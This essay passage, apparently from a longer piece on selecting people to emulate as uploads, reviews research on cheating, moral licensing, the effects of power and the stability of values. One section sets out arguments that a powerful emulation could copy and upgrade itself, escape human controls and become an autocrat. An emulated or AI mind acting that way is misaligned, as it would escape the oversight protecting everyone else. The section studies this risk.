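When you're choosing a person to emulate, how much people cheat on average matters less than whether the same people keep cheating. Personality researchers measure this tendency with *Honesty-Humility*, one of the six dimensions of the HEXACO personality questionnaire. People answer questions such as whether they would be tempted to use counterfeit money if they were sure of getting away with it. In *Who Lies?* (2018), Daniel Heck and colleagues reanalyzed 16 studies with 5,002 participants who had taken a personality questionnaire and had a chance to cheat. People who scored lower on Honesty-Humility were more likely to cheat, and no other basic trait they examined predicted cheating as consistently.

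So some people do truthfully describe their own dishonesty, at least in an anonymous study where the answers have no consequences. As in Dong and colleagues' study, private coin flips can make the link look weaker than it is, and we can work out by how much. Suppose that a share c of people always claim to have won and everyone else reports honestly. Now imagine a perfect questionnaire that identifies every cheat. The share of people who claim to have won is c + (1 − c)/2, or (1 + c)/2, and the correlation between being a cheat and claiming a win works out to

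r = √(c / (1 + c)).

If a quarter of people are cheats, r is about 0.45. Even a perfect questionnaire couldn't do better.

Researchers can get around this by having each person roll many times. Over 42 rolls, an honest person's total averages 147, with a standard deviation of about 11. Someone who exaggerated by as much as the average participant in Abeler's synthesis would report about 172. An honest person would get a total that high only about once in 75 sets of 42 rolls.

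Rema Hanna and Shing-Yi Wang had students and government nurses in India roll a die 42 times and report the results. Nurses who reported suspiciously high totals were more likely to be fraudulently absent from work. Students with high totals were more likely to want a government job, so the people who volunteer for positions of trust may not be the most trustworthy. In the Netherlands, Jan Potters and Jan Stoop overpaid some participants by bank transfer after an experiment and then asked whether the amount was correct. Those who had probably cheated in the laboratory were less likely to report the mistake. In France, Zhixin Dai, Fabio Galeotti and Marie Claire Villeval gave a similar task to passengers on public transport, and fare dodgers cheated more than passengers with tickets. Fare dodgers who had just been fined behaved more honestly than other fare dodgers, so their recent situation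 mattered too.

Abeler and colleagues conclude from these and other studies that behavior in such tasks correlates well with cheating outside the laboratory. The studies are good evidence that petty dishonesty carries over from one setting to another. But skipping work, keeping a few extra euros and riding without a ticket are common temptations with limited rewards, so these studies can't show whether people who resist them would stay honest when the stakes are high.

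Interviewers could still ask Ruth to roll a die 42 times in another room and report the total. Fair rolls would average 147, so a total of 190 would strongly suggest that she had lied. They would learn less from a total of 150, because Ruth is an accountant and may well have worked out that 42 rolls are enough to expose a large exaggeration.

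## Moral licensing: whether a good deed makes the next one less likely

Research on *moral licensing* raises the possibility that people behave less morally after a good deed than they would have without it. Suppose an interviewer learns that Ruth, one of the candidates, spent last Saturday doing a food bank's accounts for free. Most people would take this as a sign that she will also behave well on Monday. If the licensing effect were strong, a record of good deeds would be much less useful for choosing a candidate.

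### Sexist statements and a cement company

The research took off with *Moral Credentials and the Expression of Prejudice* (Monin and Miller, 2001). In its first experiment, one group of Princeton students judged whether five statements such as "Most women are not really smart" were right or wrong. A second group judged the same statements about "some women," which are harder to reject, and a third group skipped this step. The first group rejected an average of 4.2 statements and the second 2.5. All the students then imagined running a small cement company that needed someone to visit building sites and bargain with foremen. They rated whether the job suited one sex better, on a scale where 4 meant neither and 7 meant much better for men.

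Men who had judged the "most women" statements gave an average rating of 5.1, compared with 4.4 for men who had judged the "some women" statements and 4.6 for men who had seen none. So the men who had rejected the most sexism then gave the most sexist-sounding answer. Reading the statements wasn't enough to cause this, because 39 other men who rated only how ambiguous the statements were didn't show the effect. Women's ratings were about the same in all three groups.

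In a second experiment, 132 students first chose one of five applicants for a consulting job. The best-qualified applicant was a white woman or a Black man for some students and a white man for others. Students who had the chance to pick the woman or the Black man were then more likely to say that a different job, at the cement company or in a racist police force, suited a man or a white person better. They averaged 4.8, compared with 4.4 for the rest. Picking the strongest applicant involves little sacrifice, and Monin and Miller themselves describe it as very thin evidence of virtue.

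The second answer is also mild misconduct. Both stories gave students a respectable reason to prefer a man or a white officer. Monin and Miller think the students felt secure enough to say what they already believed, not that they became more prejudiced. If so, a candidate might answer an interviewer more frankly after she has had a chance to prove her good character.

### A balance to spend, or a better reading of the same act

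Psychologists have proposed two main explanations, and *Influences of Past Moral Behavior on Future Behavior* (Ferguson, Kaufmann et al., 2024) sets out what each predicts. According to the *moral credits* account, a good deed works like a deposit in a bank account. It raises a person's opinion of her own morality, and when that opinion is high enough, she can do something wrong and still see herself as moral. After her Saturday at the food bank, Ruth pads her expense claim, knows this is slightly wrong, and still feels like a decent person overall.

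According to the *moral credentials* account, a good deed changes how a person interprets their later acts. Suppose Ruth, an accountant, returned an overpayment to her firm last month. When she now enters 45 dollars for local travel, she considers it a fair estimate because she believes that someone honest enough to return money wouldn't pad a claim.

Moral credits should license many kinds of misconduct, except a blatant wrong that directly contradicts the good deed, since that would make the person look like a hypocrite. Moral credentials should license only ambiguous acts in the same area of life. Returning an overpayment, for example, can't make a forged hotel bill look innocent, because forgery is clearly dishonest.

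| Later act | Moral credits | Moral credentials |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous, same area as the good deed | Licensing | Licensing |
| Ambiguous, different area | Licensing | No licensing |
| Blatantly wrong, different area | Licensing | No licensing |
| Blatantly wrong, same area | No licensing | No licensing |

Both processes could operate in the same person. Monin and Miller favored credentials, but their experiments didn't test the central step in that explanation, which is that credentials change how people see their own answers. Ethan Meyers pointed this out in a peer review published with Chambers's *Revisiting moral licensing* (2023). The students said which job suited whom, but nobody asked them whether their own answers seemed prejudiced.

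### Correcting the average for missing studies

In 2015 Blanken and colleagues combined 91 studies and estimated the licensing effect at d = 0.31. Two years later Simbrunner and Schlegelmilch got 0.32 from 106 studies. Kuper and Bott (2019), in *Has the evidence for moral licensing been inflated by publication bias?*, then checked both datasets. In the 2017 dataset, an effect of about 0.5 appeared twice, as 3.2 and 3.5, because the paper that first reported it had mislabeled a measure of spread. After Kuper and Bott fixed such errors and merged results from the same participants, 76 effects remained, averaging 0.27.

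They then corrected for publication bias in two ways. The first, called PET-PEESE, uses the fact that a true effect shouldn't normally depend on how many people a researcher happened to recruit. Each study has a *standard error*, roughly the amount by which chance typically moves its result. For two groups of n people, it is about √(2/n), so it shrinks as studies grow. Kuper and Bott fitted a line through the effects and their standard errors, and got

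expected d = −0.05 + 1.36 × standard error.

With 30 people per group, the standard error is about 0.26, and the line gives a d of 0.30. With 1,500 per group, the standard error is about 0.04, and the line gives zero. The most likely reason for this slope is that small studies with small effects went unpublished. The corrected estimate is the line's value at a standard error of zero, −0.05, which is the effect expected from an infinitely large study. If that value had differed reliably from zero, the method would have required a second line, based on the square of the standard error, which works better when there is a real effect.

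The second correction, a *selection model*, estimates how likely nonsignificant results are to reach the dataset compared with significant ones. If they are half as likely, each one in the dataset stands for two, which lowers the average. The model's estimates are the average effect, variation between studies and reporting probability that together best explain the observed results. The estimated average effect was a d of 0.18.

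Neither number is clearly right. PET-PEESE can overcorrect, especially if researchers also massaged their data. The selection model can undercorrect if journals accept results that just miss significance, and some licensing papers did report such results as support. When Kuper and Bott allowed for this in an exploratory analysis, the selection model's estimate also fell to about 0.05 or lower. The 95 percent intervals of the two main estimates overlap between 0.06 and 0.16, so both are consistent with a very small effect.

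### Repeating the experiments

Large replications do not need such corrections. The biggest, Many Labs 3, repeated Monin and Miller's first experiment with more than 3,000 people and got a d of 0.15, compared with 0.87 originally. That is reliably above zero and falls inside the narrow overlap. The replication did not find the original difference between men and women. *Be careful what you wish for* (2016), a commentary from the original researchers, notes that their theory had never predicted that difference.

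The second experiment has replicated less well. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Licensing via Credentials*, repeated it online with 932 Americans after a journal platform had reviewed and accepted their plan. For ethnicity, the effect was between 0.02 and 0.08, depending on which participants they excluded. For gender, the effect was in the opposite direction, at −0.38 to −0.50, so people who had the chance to hire a woman were less inclined to call the cement job a man's job.

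Another well-known finding was that people who wrote about their own good traits then gave less to charity. Blanken and colleagues tried to reproduce that line of research with samples of 105, 150 and 940 people, and failed each time (*Three Attempts to Replicate the Moral Licensing Effect*, 2014).

Researchers who repeat studies usually pick famous ones, which may not represent the field. In *Moral Licensing*, Donnelly, Mehta and colleagues therefore drew studies at random from about 110 that they could run online. Twenty-two doctoral students each preregistered and repeated one, with 2.5 times the original number of participants. Licensing had appeared in 73 percent of the original findings, but it appeared in 8 percent of the 25 findings in the replications. Another 20 percent showed the opposite effect, and 72 percent showed no significant effect.

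These failures are only weak evidence against a small licensing effect. Donnelly and colleagues calculate that a typical original study had only an 11 percent chance of detecting an effect as small as the one the replication found. With 2.5 times as many people, that chance rises to only about 20 percent, so many of the replications would also have missed it. They do rule out a large, easily produced effect, at least online.

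### When one good deed leads to another

The reverse of licensing is *moral consistency*, in which a good deed makes the next one more likely. Salespeople and charities have long used it in the *foot-in-the-door* technique, making a small request before a bigger one. In a 1979 study, people who had agreed to help promote a blood drive were more likely to sign up to give blood. A common explanation is that people learn who they are partly by watching what they do. Someone who has helped with a blood drive concludes that she is the kind of person who supports blood donation, so she signs up to give.

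Earlier meta-analyses of moral licensing left out studies that weren't designed to look for it. Ferguson and colleagues combined those studies with the ones that were. They excluded studies that compared people who recalled a good deed only with people who recalled a bad one, since guilt could explain that difference. Across 217 effects and 31,242 people, the average effect was 0.04, which is indistinguishable from zero.

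That average combines opposite results. In foot-in-the-door studies with charitable requests, one good deed made another more likely (an effect of 0.44). In the remaining studies of whether people did a second good deed, the first had practically no effect (0.03). Licensing appeared only when the second act was bad, such as cheating or discriminating. Even that effect (0.25) is doubtful, because the PET-PEESE correction reduced it to −0.04.

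Neither the credits account nor the credentials account explained the pattern. Ferguson and colleagues first classed bad acts as blatant and failures to do good as ambiguous. With this sorting, licensing appeared when people did something bad in the same area as their good deed, where the credits account predicts none. Where the credentials account most clearly predicts licensing, people were slightly more likely to act consistently with their good deed. But this sorting is crude. It counts Monin and Miller's cement-company question as blatant discrimination, although they designed it to be ambiguous. When Ferguson and colleagues judged ambiguity case by case, all of these effects shrank to about zero.

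Researchers have proposed other conditions that might determine whether a good deed leads to consistency or licensing. Mullen and Monin's review, *Consistency Versus Licensing Effects of Past Moral Behavior* (2016), concludes that people tend toward consistency when they think abstractly about how a good deed connects to their values, and toward licensing when they think concretely about what they have done. On this view, Ruth would be more likely to behave well on Monday if she thought "I care about people who need food" than if she thought "I did eight hours." Individual studies have also found consistency more likely when the deed required a sacrifice, when it lay further in the past, or when people saw it as a sign of commitment rather than progress toward a goal.

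The combined data give this idea little support, though it is plausible. Ferguson and colleagues compared studies that directed people's attention to their identity with studies that directed it to their behavior, and found no reliable difference. People acted more consistently after performing a good deed than after imagining one, as the cost explanation predicts. But this difference was no longer reliable once the analysis accounted for which studies used the foot-in-the-door technique. That technique may work partly because it is awkward to refuse a request just after agreeing to another.

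### Whether anyone is watching

Rotella, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Observation Moderates the Moral Licensing Effect*, suspect that replications may have failed because licensing is mostly about reputation. Once people have shown an observer that they are good, they can relax a little without losing the observer's respect, because keeping a good reputation takes less effort than building one. Online participants have nobody to impress, so moving experiments from laboratories to the internet could have made a real effect disappear.

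To test this, they gathered 115 experiments with 21,770 participants and had coders rate how closely anyone had watched. These are the average effects before and after correction for publication bias:

| | Effects | People | Uncorrected g | Corrected g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone or online | 70 | 15,313 | 0.13 | −0.01 |
| Others present but not watching | 38 | 3,138 | 0.27 | 0.00 |
| Openly observed | 11 | 546 | 0.65 | 0.51 |

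This is the best evidence so far that licensing depends on an audience, and Rotella and colleagues had preregistered the prediction. But the figure for openly observed people is uncertain, with a plausible range from 0.00 to 0.79, and the evidence for an effect disappeared in one of six checks with different starting assumptions. The observed studies also had only about 50 people each, compared with nearly 220 in the unobserved ones. On Kuper and Bott's line, studies of 50 people would show an effect of about 0.33 even if licensing didn't exist, which is about half of the uncorrected 0.65. Rotella and colleagues did correct for publication bias, but 11 small studies provide little data for the correction.

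The comparison is also between different experiments, which may differ in more than whether participants were observed. There is little direct experimental evidence. In their third experiment, Monin and Miller had some students hire a Black applicant in front of one experimenter and answer the police question for another, who supposedly didn't know about the first choice. These students favored a white officer about as much as those who dealt with a single experimenter (4.8 and 4.9, compared with 4.2 without the credential). Monin and Miller concluded that credentials work at least partly through a person's self-image, since the second experimenter had no reason to think well of the students. But the experiment had only 30 students in three groups, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference between one audience and two. Rotella and colleagues call the evidence on self-image inconclusive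 and note that the unobserved studies weren't designed to test it directly. A large preregistered experiment that randomly assigns people to be watched or left alone would do more to settle the question than another meta-analysis.

### What a good record is worth

Licensing gives interviewers little reason to discount a candidate's good deeds. If a candidate's record on nine honesty tests is two standard deviations above average, we would expect her next act to be 0.82 standard deviations more honest than average, based on the correlation of 0.41 calculated earlier from Hartshorne and May's data. Subtracting all of Kuper and Bott's higher estimate of the licensing effect, 0.18, still leaves her 0.64 above average. For unobserved conduct, the corrected estimate suggests subtracting nothing. Any licensing effect may also be short-lived. Ferguson and colleagues included only studies that measured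 both acts in one session, so their results can't show whether the effect lasts for days, let alone years.

People can behave badly in private without showing a licensing effect, because the effect is a difference between people who have just done something good and people who haven't. It is zero when both groups behave equally badly. Suppose that when colleagues can see the expense forms, 10 percent of accountants pad them after an ordinary week and 20 percent after a week of charity work, while in private 40 percent pad them after either kind of week. Licensing then occurs only in public, but private conduct is much worse. If Rotella and colleagues are right about reputation, some of the good deeds and some of the honesty on a public record came from a wish to look good to others. The "unobserved" participants in these experiments also knew that researchers would read their answers, so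 the experiments only partly reproduced what it is like to act when nobody is watching.

The emulation would also have an unusually strong credential, because it might begin with the memory that experts had spent months examining its character and had chosen it above everyone else. No experiment has tested a credential nearly as strong, and results from students who picked the best job applicant may not apply to the emulation.

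A candidate's claims about her virtue deserve less trust than her record, partly because people may seek moral credentials when they expect to need them. In *The strategic pursuit of moral credentials*, Merritt, Effron and colleagues (2012) led participants to expect that they would soon do something that could look racist, such as turning down a Black job applicant. These participants then tried harder to show that they weren't racist. The three studies date from the same period as many licensing findings that later failed to replicate, so they need repeating. Good deeds can also be a response to bad ones. In a second meta-analysis of 132 effects, Ferguson and colleagues found that people did somewhat more good after doing something bad (g = 0.27). A sudden burst of charity shortly before the interviews might therefore be a reason to ask what came before it.

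Interviewers may also excuse a candidate's bad behavior because of her good deeds. According to *Moral Observer-Licensing in Cyberspace*, people condemn a hit-and-run or an affair less when they know that the culprit has helped the homeless, and employees put up with more abuse from a boss who has behaved morally in the past. Interviewers who have just heard about the food bank may judge Ruth's 45-dollar taxi fare too leniently. They could guard against this by asking a colleague who knows nothing else about her to review her old expense claims.

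## Whether values hold when power and time change the person

Several writers on emulation doubt that it would be enough for interviewers to find a candidate who is as honest and kind as she claims to be, because she would never have held anything like the power her copy might have.

### The objection from power

In *3. Uploading*, part of a series of essays begun in 2023, Roger Dearnaley argues that an *upload*, an emulation of a particular person, wouldn't be safe just because it had human values. He says having human desires is very different from caring about other people's desires, which is unusual enough to have its own name, love. By his standard, a truly aligned agent would want only what is best for others, and would preserve itself only to keep helping them. Even very good parents aren't that selfless. Most people have a conscience, but societies still need locks, police and courts,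 and an upload that could copy and upgrade itself might escape such controls. Dearnaley thinks even a very moral person with superhuman abilities could turn into a "micromanaging prescriptive autocrat." He concludes that uploading would be safe only if people had already built an aligned AI smart enough to police the uploads.

Much of this argument holds even if the person never changes. A decent person who puts her own family first, as nearly everyone does, would still do so as a powerful emulation, with much larger effects on everybody else. Dearnaley's standard is very demanding, since a candidate could fall far short of it and still be safer than whoever or whatever would otherwise hold the power. But he also claims that power would make a good candidate worse, and an interview could not detect that change in advance even if it perfectly revealed the candidate's present values.

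Cole Wyeth is more hopeful. In *Alignment as uploading with more steps* (2025), he argues that an emulation could stay close to its original's goals, and says he would trust his own. One reader objected that some executives and politicians are amoral or manipulative. Wyeth answered that he had more than ten uploads in mind, and that if some turned out to be sociopaths, the others could band together and enforce norms, as people do now. In a separate exchange under the essay, Wei Dai called uploading carefully selected candidates "somewhat ok" but "a lot scarier" than his own plan, a long pause in AI development, partly because "power corrupts." Wyeth didn't answer that point directly, but he said that he would choose the first uploads carefully, and that if he were among them he would try to upload many others instead of ruling alone.

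Wyeth's answer protects against a few bad choices, but not if power corrupts most people. Suppose eleven uploads have equal power, and each has an independent 20 percent chance of abusing it. The chance that most of them abuse it is about 1 percent. If each has an 80 percent chance, that chance rises to about 99 percent. Eleven copies of one person wouldn't be independent, because they would share her weaknesses. But an upload with ten equals has less power than one that rules alone, so power may corrupt it less.

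### Power over other people's pay

In 1972 the psychologist David Kipnis had 28 business students supervise workers in a simulated company. Half could give raises, cut pay or transfer workers, and the rest could only persuade. According to MacLellan's (2013) summary of the results in *Replication of Kipnis' "Does Power Corrupt?"*, students with these powers relied on persuasion in only 32 of 198 attempts to influence a worker. They also thought less of their workers and were more likely to attribute the workers' effort to outside causes such as pay. Only 35 percent wanted to meet their worker for a coffee or a soda, compared with 79 percent of the students without these powers.

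Corruption is too strong a word for this, since a supervisor who has just offered a raise has good reason to think the money explains the extra effort. But the experiment suggests how power could reduce someone's respect for others before she decides to be selfish. If she can always pay or threaten people, she rarely finds out what they would have done willingly.

MacLellan repeated the experiment with seven students. He reported that they hardly used their powers and suggested that norms had changed. However, he counted only threats of punishment, and every student who could offer a raise did so. Seven people are also too few to show a change in norms.

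Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues (2015), in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, gave students at a Swiss business school power over each other's earnings. In their first study, 162 anonymous leaders each made one decision about pay for themselves and for followers sitting in the same room. An estimated 39 percent of leaders with one follower and three options chose a selfish option that reduced the group's total pay. The figure was 61 percent for leaders with three followers, 59 percent for those with one follower and a fourth, even more selfish option, and 78 percent for those with both three followers and the fourth option.

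Their second study bears more directly on the gap between professed values and behavior. Before anyone knew who would lead, all the students said what a responsible leader should do. About 97 percent chose either the default payments or an even split, and the experimenters told everyone the result. Then 168 leaders made 15 decisions each, in three stages of five. All began with one follower. In the second stage, 72 of them got two more followers, and in the third they also got the very selfish option. These were the payments, in points worth two cents each:

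| | Leader | Follower, if there is one | Each follower, if there are three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 100 | 70 | 70 |
| Selfish | 150 | 10 | 50 |
| Very selfish (third stage only) | 250 | not available | 10 |

Among leaders who had endorsed a fair option, 53 percent of those who received no extra power broke their own stated standard by choosing selfishly at least once in the last two stages. Among those who received extra power, 81 percent did.

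The comparison slightly exaggerates the effect of power, because the two groups already differed a little in the first stage, when their power was equal. The change over time is clearer. The estimated chance that a leader would choose selfishly in all five rounds of a stage rose from 20 to 39 percent in the group that gained power and stayed at about 14 percent in the other group.

Honesty scores from the HEXACO questionnaire predicted who was less selfish at the start, but they didn't detectably weaken the effect of power. Bendahan and colleagues conclude that honesty gave leaders no protection. That may be too strong, since 168 leaders is a small sample for detecting such a difference, and the honest leaders were still less selfish to begin with. Power had a larger effect on leaders with high testosterone, but that finding also needs to be repeated in a bigger sample.

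### Whether the leaders changed

Bendahan and colleagues explain their results with a simple model. Suppose that x is how far a leader goes in taking money for herself, and that n is the most that the social norm allows. Her satisfaction is

U = L + l·x − c(p)·max(x − n, 0),

where L is her starting pay, l is what she gains from each further step, and c(p) is the discomfort of each step beyond the norm. Bendahan and colleagues assume that this discomfort falls as her power p rises. Once she has reached the norm, going further is worthwhile only if l is larger than c(p). The gain per step stays the same, so in this model power can turn a fair leader into a selfish one only by making the violation bother her less.

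But discomfort may not grow in proportion to the amount taken. If breaking the norm at all feels as bad to a leader as losing 2 dollars, she will refuse the selfish option, which pays her an extra dollar, and accept the very selfish one, which pays an extra 3 dollars. Her behavior changes even though her values don't. The extra followers may also have made the ordinary selfish option look less cruel, because it took 20 points from each of three people instead of 60 from one.

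Giurge, van Dijke and colleagues (2019) found some evidence that power affects moral thinking as well. In a similar experiment with paid decisions, reported in *Does power corrupt the mind?*, leaders with more followers reasoned about moral issues in a less principled way. CU Boulder's *More power leads to more dehumanization, says CU-Boulder study* (2013) describes two experiments with about 300 students, in which those randomly given more powerful roles attributed fewer uniquely human traits to their less powerful peers. Power may therefore have changed how they saw other people even if it didn't change their principles.

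### Feeling powerful

Much of the other research changes only people's sense of their own power, often by asking them to write about a time when they had power. This method, called *power priming*, is cheap but imitates power poorly, because participants may guess what the experimenters expect and usually have little or nothing to gain.

Power may let people act on whatever they already care about. *Does power corrupt or enable?* (DeCelles, DeRue and colleagues, 2012) studied this idea with a survey of working adults and a laboratory experiment. Feeling powerful went with less selfish behavior in people with a strong *moral identity*, meaning that being moral was central to how they saw themselves, and with more selfish behavior in people with a weak one. If this is right, power could make a well-chosen candidate better.

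Interviewers would still have to measure moral identity, usually by asking about it. In Dong and colleagues' experiments, such answers did not reliably predict who would honor a private coin flip. The moral identity finding is also hard to reconcile with the Swiss study, in which even the more honest leaders became more selfish. However, honesty and moral identity are different measures, and only the Swiss leaders had increasing power over real money.

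*Power Increases Hypocrisy* (Lammers, Stapel and Galinsky, 2010) is less reassuring. In its first experiment, 61 Dutch students recalled having either high or low power. Some then judged whether people may overreport their travel expenses, while others rolled dice in private for lottery tickets. Students who had recalled high power were stricter about expenses but claimed more tickets. In three more experiments, with 172 students, people who felt powerful were more lenient toward themselves than toward others about speeding, undeclared income and keeping an abandoned bicycle. In a last experiment, people who recalled power they thought they hadn't deserved were stricter with themselves than with others. By that logic, an emulation that experts had picked for its good character would be especially at risk of hypocrisy, because it would probably feel entitled to its position.

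The evidence for this is thin. In the first experiment, some students judged expenses and others rolled the dice, and each of the four groups had only about 15 people. The difference in strictness wasn't statistically significant. The accepted manuscript also contains an arithmetic slip, since its statistics for the next three experiments imply at least 188 participants but the text gives 172.

Diederik Stapel, one of the three authors, committed research fraud. In August 2011, three young researchers he supervised reported irregularities in his published data, and his university suspended him soon afterwards, according to Scientific American. The final investigation found fraud in 55 of his publications, according to Univers' *Levelt* (2012). Journals had retracted 58 papers by July 2019, according to Science Integrity Digest's *Fabrication the Diederik Stapel case* (2019), which also quotes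 his admission that he invented studies that never happened.

Stapel's name on a paper doesn't prove that its data are false. For example, Tilburg University marks *Power increases infidelity among men and women* (2011), which he wrote with Lammers and others, as not fraudulent. That judgment doesn't cover the hypocrisy paper, which would be a weak basis for predicting how a powerful person behaves even if all its data were genuine.

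Power priming has problems that go beyond Stapel. Many Labs 3, the project that repeated Monin and Miller's licensing experiment, also repeated one by Galinsky and colleagues. In the original, recalling a time when they had power made people worse at recognizing what others did and didn't know. The much larger replication found practically no effect. This is a good reason to give more weight to the experiments with real money, though it doesn't show that real power is harmless.

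A field experiment described by LSE followed 108 managers in real workplaces over ten workdays. They did an exercise designed to make them feel powerful on half of the days and a neutral one on the others, so the researchers could compare how the same person got along with coworkers on both kinds of day. The researchers report results largely in line with Lord Acton's saying that power tends to corrupt, though a morning exercise is very different from a promotion.

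### Changed, revealed or selected

Suppose Ruth's firm makes her finance director, and her false claims grow from tens of dollars to thousands. Power may have changed her, so she now thinks the rules are for other people. Or it may have revealed what she would always have done if large claims had been this easy. A third process, selection, can make directors as a group less honest than accountants if the people who most want control push hardest for the job, though it can't explain why Ruth got worse. Dearnaley allows for this when he notes that the autocrats in history books may be a biased sample. In the Indian die-roll study, too, students who probably cheated were more likely to want government jobs.

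Experimenters can rule out selection by assigning power at random, as Bendahan and colleagues did. To tell whether power changed people's priorities or revealed them, they would also need to take the power away again. If Ruth returned to her old job and immediately went back to small false claims, power had probably revealed her priorities, but if she kept making large ones where she could, it had probably changed them. The Swiss leaders' power never decreased, so their behavior can't settle the question. A change that lasted exactly as long as the power did would look like revelation, but the difference would hardly matter for an emulation that kept its power.

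Accountability alone can change how honestly officials behave, as evidence from Brazil shows. Brazilian mayors may serve only two terms in a row, and the federal government has audited randomly chosen municipalities. Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan used the audit reports in *Electoral Accountability and Corruption* (2011) and found that mayors who could still be reelected misappropriated 27 percent less money than those who could not. Second-term mayors might be a different kind of politician, or might have learned how to steal, so Ferraz and Finan also compared them with first-term mayors who later won reelection and with first-term mayors who had earlier political experience, and the difference remained.

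First-term and second-term mayors held the same office, so the size of their power can't explain the difference in how much they stole. The most likely explanation is that some first-term mayors would have stolen more if they hadn't needed the voters again. An interviewer would have learned too little about this from their clean first terms. Second-term mayors still had to worry about auditors and judges, while a powerful emulation might answer to nobody.

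The three explanations call for different precautions. If power mainly selects the wrong people, interviewers should be wary of volunteers and look for candidates who don't want the role. If it mainly reveals people, interviewers need to see the candidate in situations where she has a lot to gain and little to fear. If it changes people, no information gathered beforehand is enough, and the safest course is to give her emulation less power. The kind of power may also matter. *Power corrupts, but control doesn't* attributes the antisocial effects of high positions to power over others, not to control over one's own life. If that is right, an emulation could have much control over its own circumstances without becoming much more dangerous.

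### How stable values are over the years

People also change without gaining power. Wyeth expects an emulation to drift away from its original unless someone takes steps to prevent it. When a reader said that his own values had changed in ten years, Wyeth replied that we usually endorse such changes. The reader answered that this is mostly a tautology, because we judge the change by the values we have now, and that he could imagine a version of himself hundreds of years from now that he would find horrifying.

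The values people report are fairly stable over a few years. In *Values Stability and Change in Adulthood* (2016), Taciano Milfont, Petar Milojev and Chris Sibley followed almost 4,000 New Zealand adults for three years. People who had cared more than others about helping those around them, for example, mostly still did at the end. But in the four studies in *The Structure of Intraindividual Value Change* (2009), by Anat Bardi and colleagues, people whose lives had changed more also showed larger changes in their values.

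Researchers have followed personality traits for longer. In 2000, Brent Roberts and Wendy DelVecchio combined 152 long-term studies. Over about seven years, the correlation between people's earlier and later trait scores was 0.54 in the college years, 0.64 around age 30 and about 0.74 after 50. An older candidate's personality would therefore probably be more stable than a younger one's, at least while she remained an ordinary human being.

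Nobody knows how far such numbers extend. If every seven years weakened the link by the same factor, the correlation after 70 years would be

0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05,

so the original scores would tell us almost nothing about the person. In practice, correlations fall more slowly than this as the interval grows, which suggests that part of a person's character persists. But the data end with the human lifespan. An emulation running at 100 times human speed would live through the three years of the New Zealand study in 11 days, and through 70 years in little more than eight months. Restarting it regularly from the original scan could limit the drift, but not what happens between restarts.

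These studies also rely mostly on questionnaires, so they show that people keep professing similar values, but their conduct could still have changed. The correlations could also stay high even if everyone's values shifted equally. And the participants mostly kept their bodies, their families and their place among people who could object to what they did, while an emulation might lose all of these on its first day. Judging by Bardi and colleagues' results, we should least expect a person's values to stay stable after a life change that large.

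## Which of a person's values an emulation would carry

Even if a person's values never changed, they could be hard to identify. When someone professes one thing and does another, observers can disagree about which reflects what that person really values.

Take Simon, who decides who gets into a city's free summer music program. He sincerely believes that every child should have the same chance, and he once turned down a large donation because the donor wanted a place for his son. When two colleagues read the applications with him, his friends' children are no more likely to get in than anyone else's. But Simon fills late vacancies alone, and nobody reviews his choices. His friends' children make up a tenth of the waiting list and get nearly half of these places. He always finds a reason, such as how keen the child is. Sometimes he notices how much he enjoys doing a friend a favor, and he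 wishes he enjoyed it less.

### Judging Simon by his choices

Economists often infer people's preferences from their choices. If Simon could have given a vacancy to a stranger's child and gave it to a friend's child instead, he has a *revealed preference* for the friend's child. This approach is appealing because Simon can profess equality without giving anything up. An economist could even fit the rejected donation into a single ranking, in which fairness matters more to Simon than money but less than pleasing his friends, as long as nobody finds out.

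In *Rational Fools* (1977), the economist Amartya Sen objected that economists expected a single preference ranking to represent a person's interests, his welfare, his idea of what should be done and his actual choices, all at once. Sen wrote that someone who had no use for these distinctions would be "a bit of a fool" (quoted in *Sen on Economic Rationality*, 2006).

Sen's argument depends on separating narrow self-interest from sympathy and commitment, as Peter and Schmid (2005) explain in *Symposium on Rationality and Commitment*. If Simon helps a stranger's child because he feels miserable when the child misses out, he acts from sympathy, and helping makes him feel better. If he would feel no worse either way but gives the child the place because that is fair, he acts from commitment. *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012) notes that a choice can also be a compromise between several such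 considerations.

The same choice can therefore have different causes, which would lead to different choices elsewhere. When his colleagues are in the room, Simon might choose fairly out of commitment or out of fear for his reputation. A defender of revealed preference can rightly reply that we should observe more of his choices, including the ones he makes alone. Interviewers would learn more from the list of late vacancies than from another conversation about equality. But nobody has a record of what Simon would choose as a powerful emulation, so interviewers need some idea of why he chose as he did to predict that.

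### The desires he endorses

In a 1971 paper, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt wrote about what people want their own desires to be. He described an unwilling addict who wants a drug but also wants this desire not to move him to act. If the addict takes the drug anyway, he can say that the force that moved him was not his own. Frankfurt contrasted him with a "wanton," who may also have conflicting desires but doesn't care which one he acts on.

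On a view of this kind, Simon's real values are egalitarian, because he wishes he were less drawn to helping his friends. According to *Do you believe in Deep Down?* (Jahn and Beck, 2023), the philosopher David Lewis similarly held that to value something is to desire to desire it. Such a view captures a real difference between Simon and someone who is proud of favoring friends. If both saw the figures for the late vacancies, Simon would be much more likely to welcome a rule against favoritism.

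But the philosopher Gary Watson objected in 1975 that a desire about a desire is still only a desire, and it isn't obvious why it should have more authority than the others. Simon may wish he were less partial because he cares about the other children, or because he likes to think of himself as fair. Even the example of the addict may not support Frankfurt's view. Many people feel that a reluctant heroin user's craving is not part of her true self, but Knobe argues in *Second-Order Desires Are Not What Matters* (2024) that her desires about her desires don't explain why people feel this way.

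Frankfurt's view may also excuse too much. Critics say it can't distinguish weakness of will from compulsion, since in both cases the person acts on a desire she doesn't endorse. *What is the difference between weakness of will and compulsion?* tries to fix this by proposing that a compulsive person acts on a desire in order to get rid of it, not because she approves of what she desires. Simon helps his friends because he likes seeing their children get in, not to quiet an urge, so by this test the favoritism belongs to him more than the craving belongs to the addict.

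### Acting against his own judgment

Whether Simon's will is weak depends on what he thinks when he fills a vacancy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* (2008) gives the example of Jimmy, who chooses a food he considers less healthy than another. This isn't odd, because he may think taste matters more today. Similarly, Simon might admit that a choice is unfair and still think it best overall because he owes a friend a great deal. He would then be acting on his judgment, and the principle he professes would leave out what he thinks he owes his friends.

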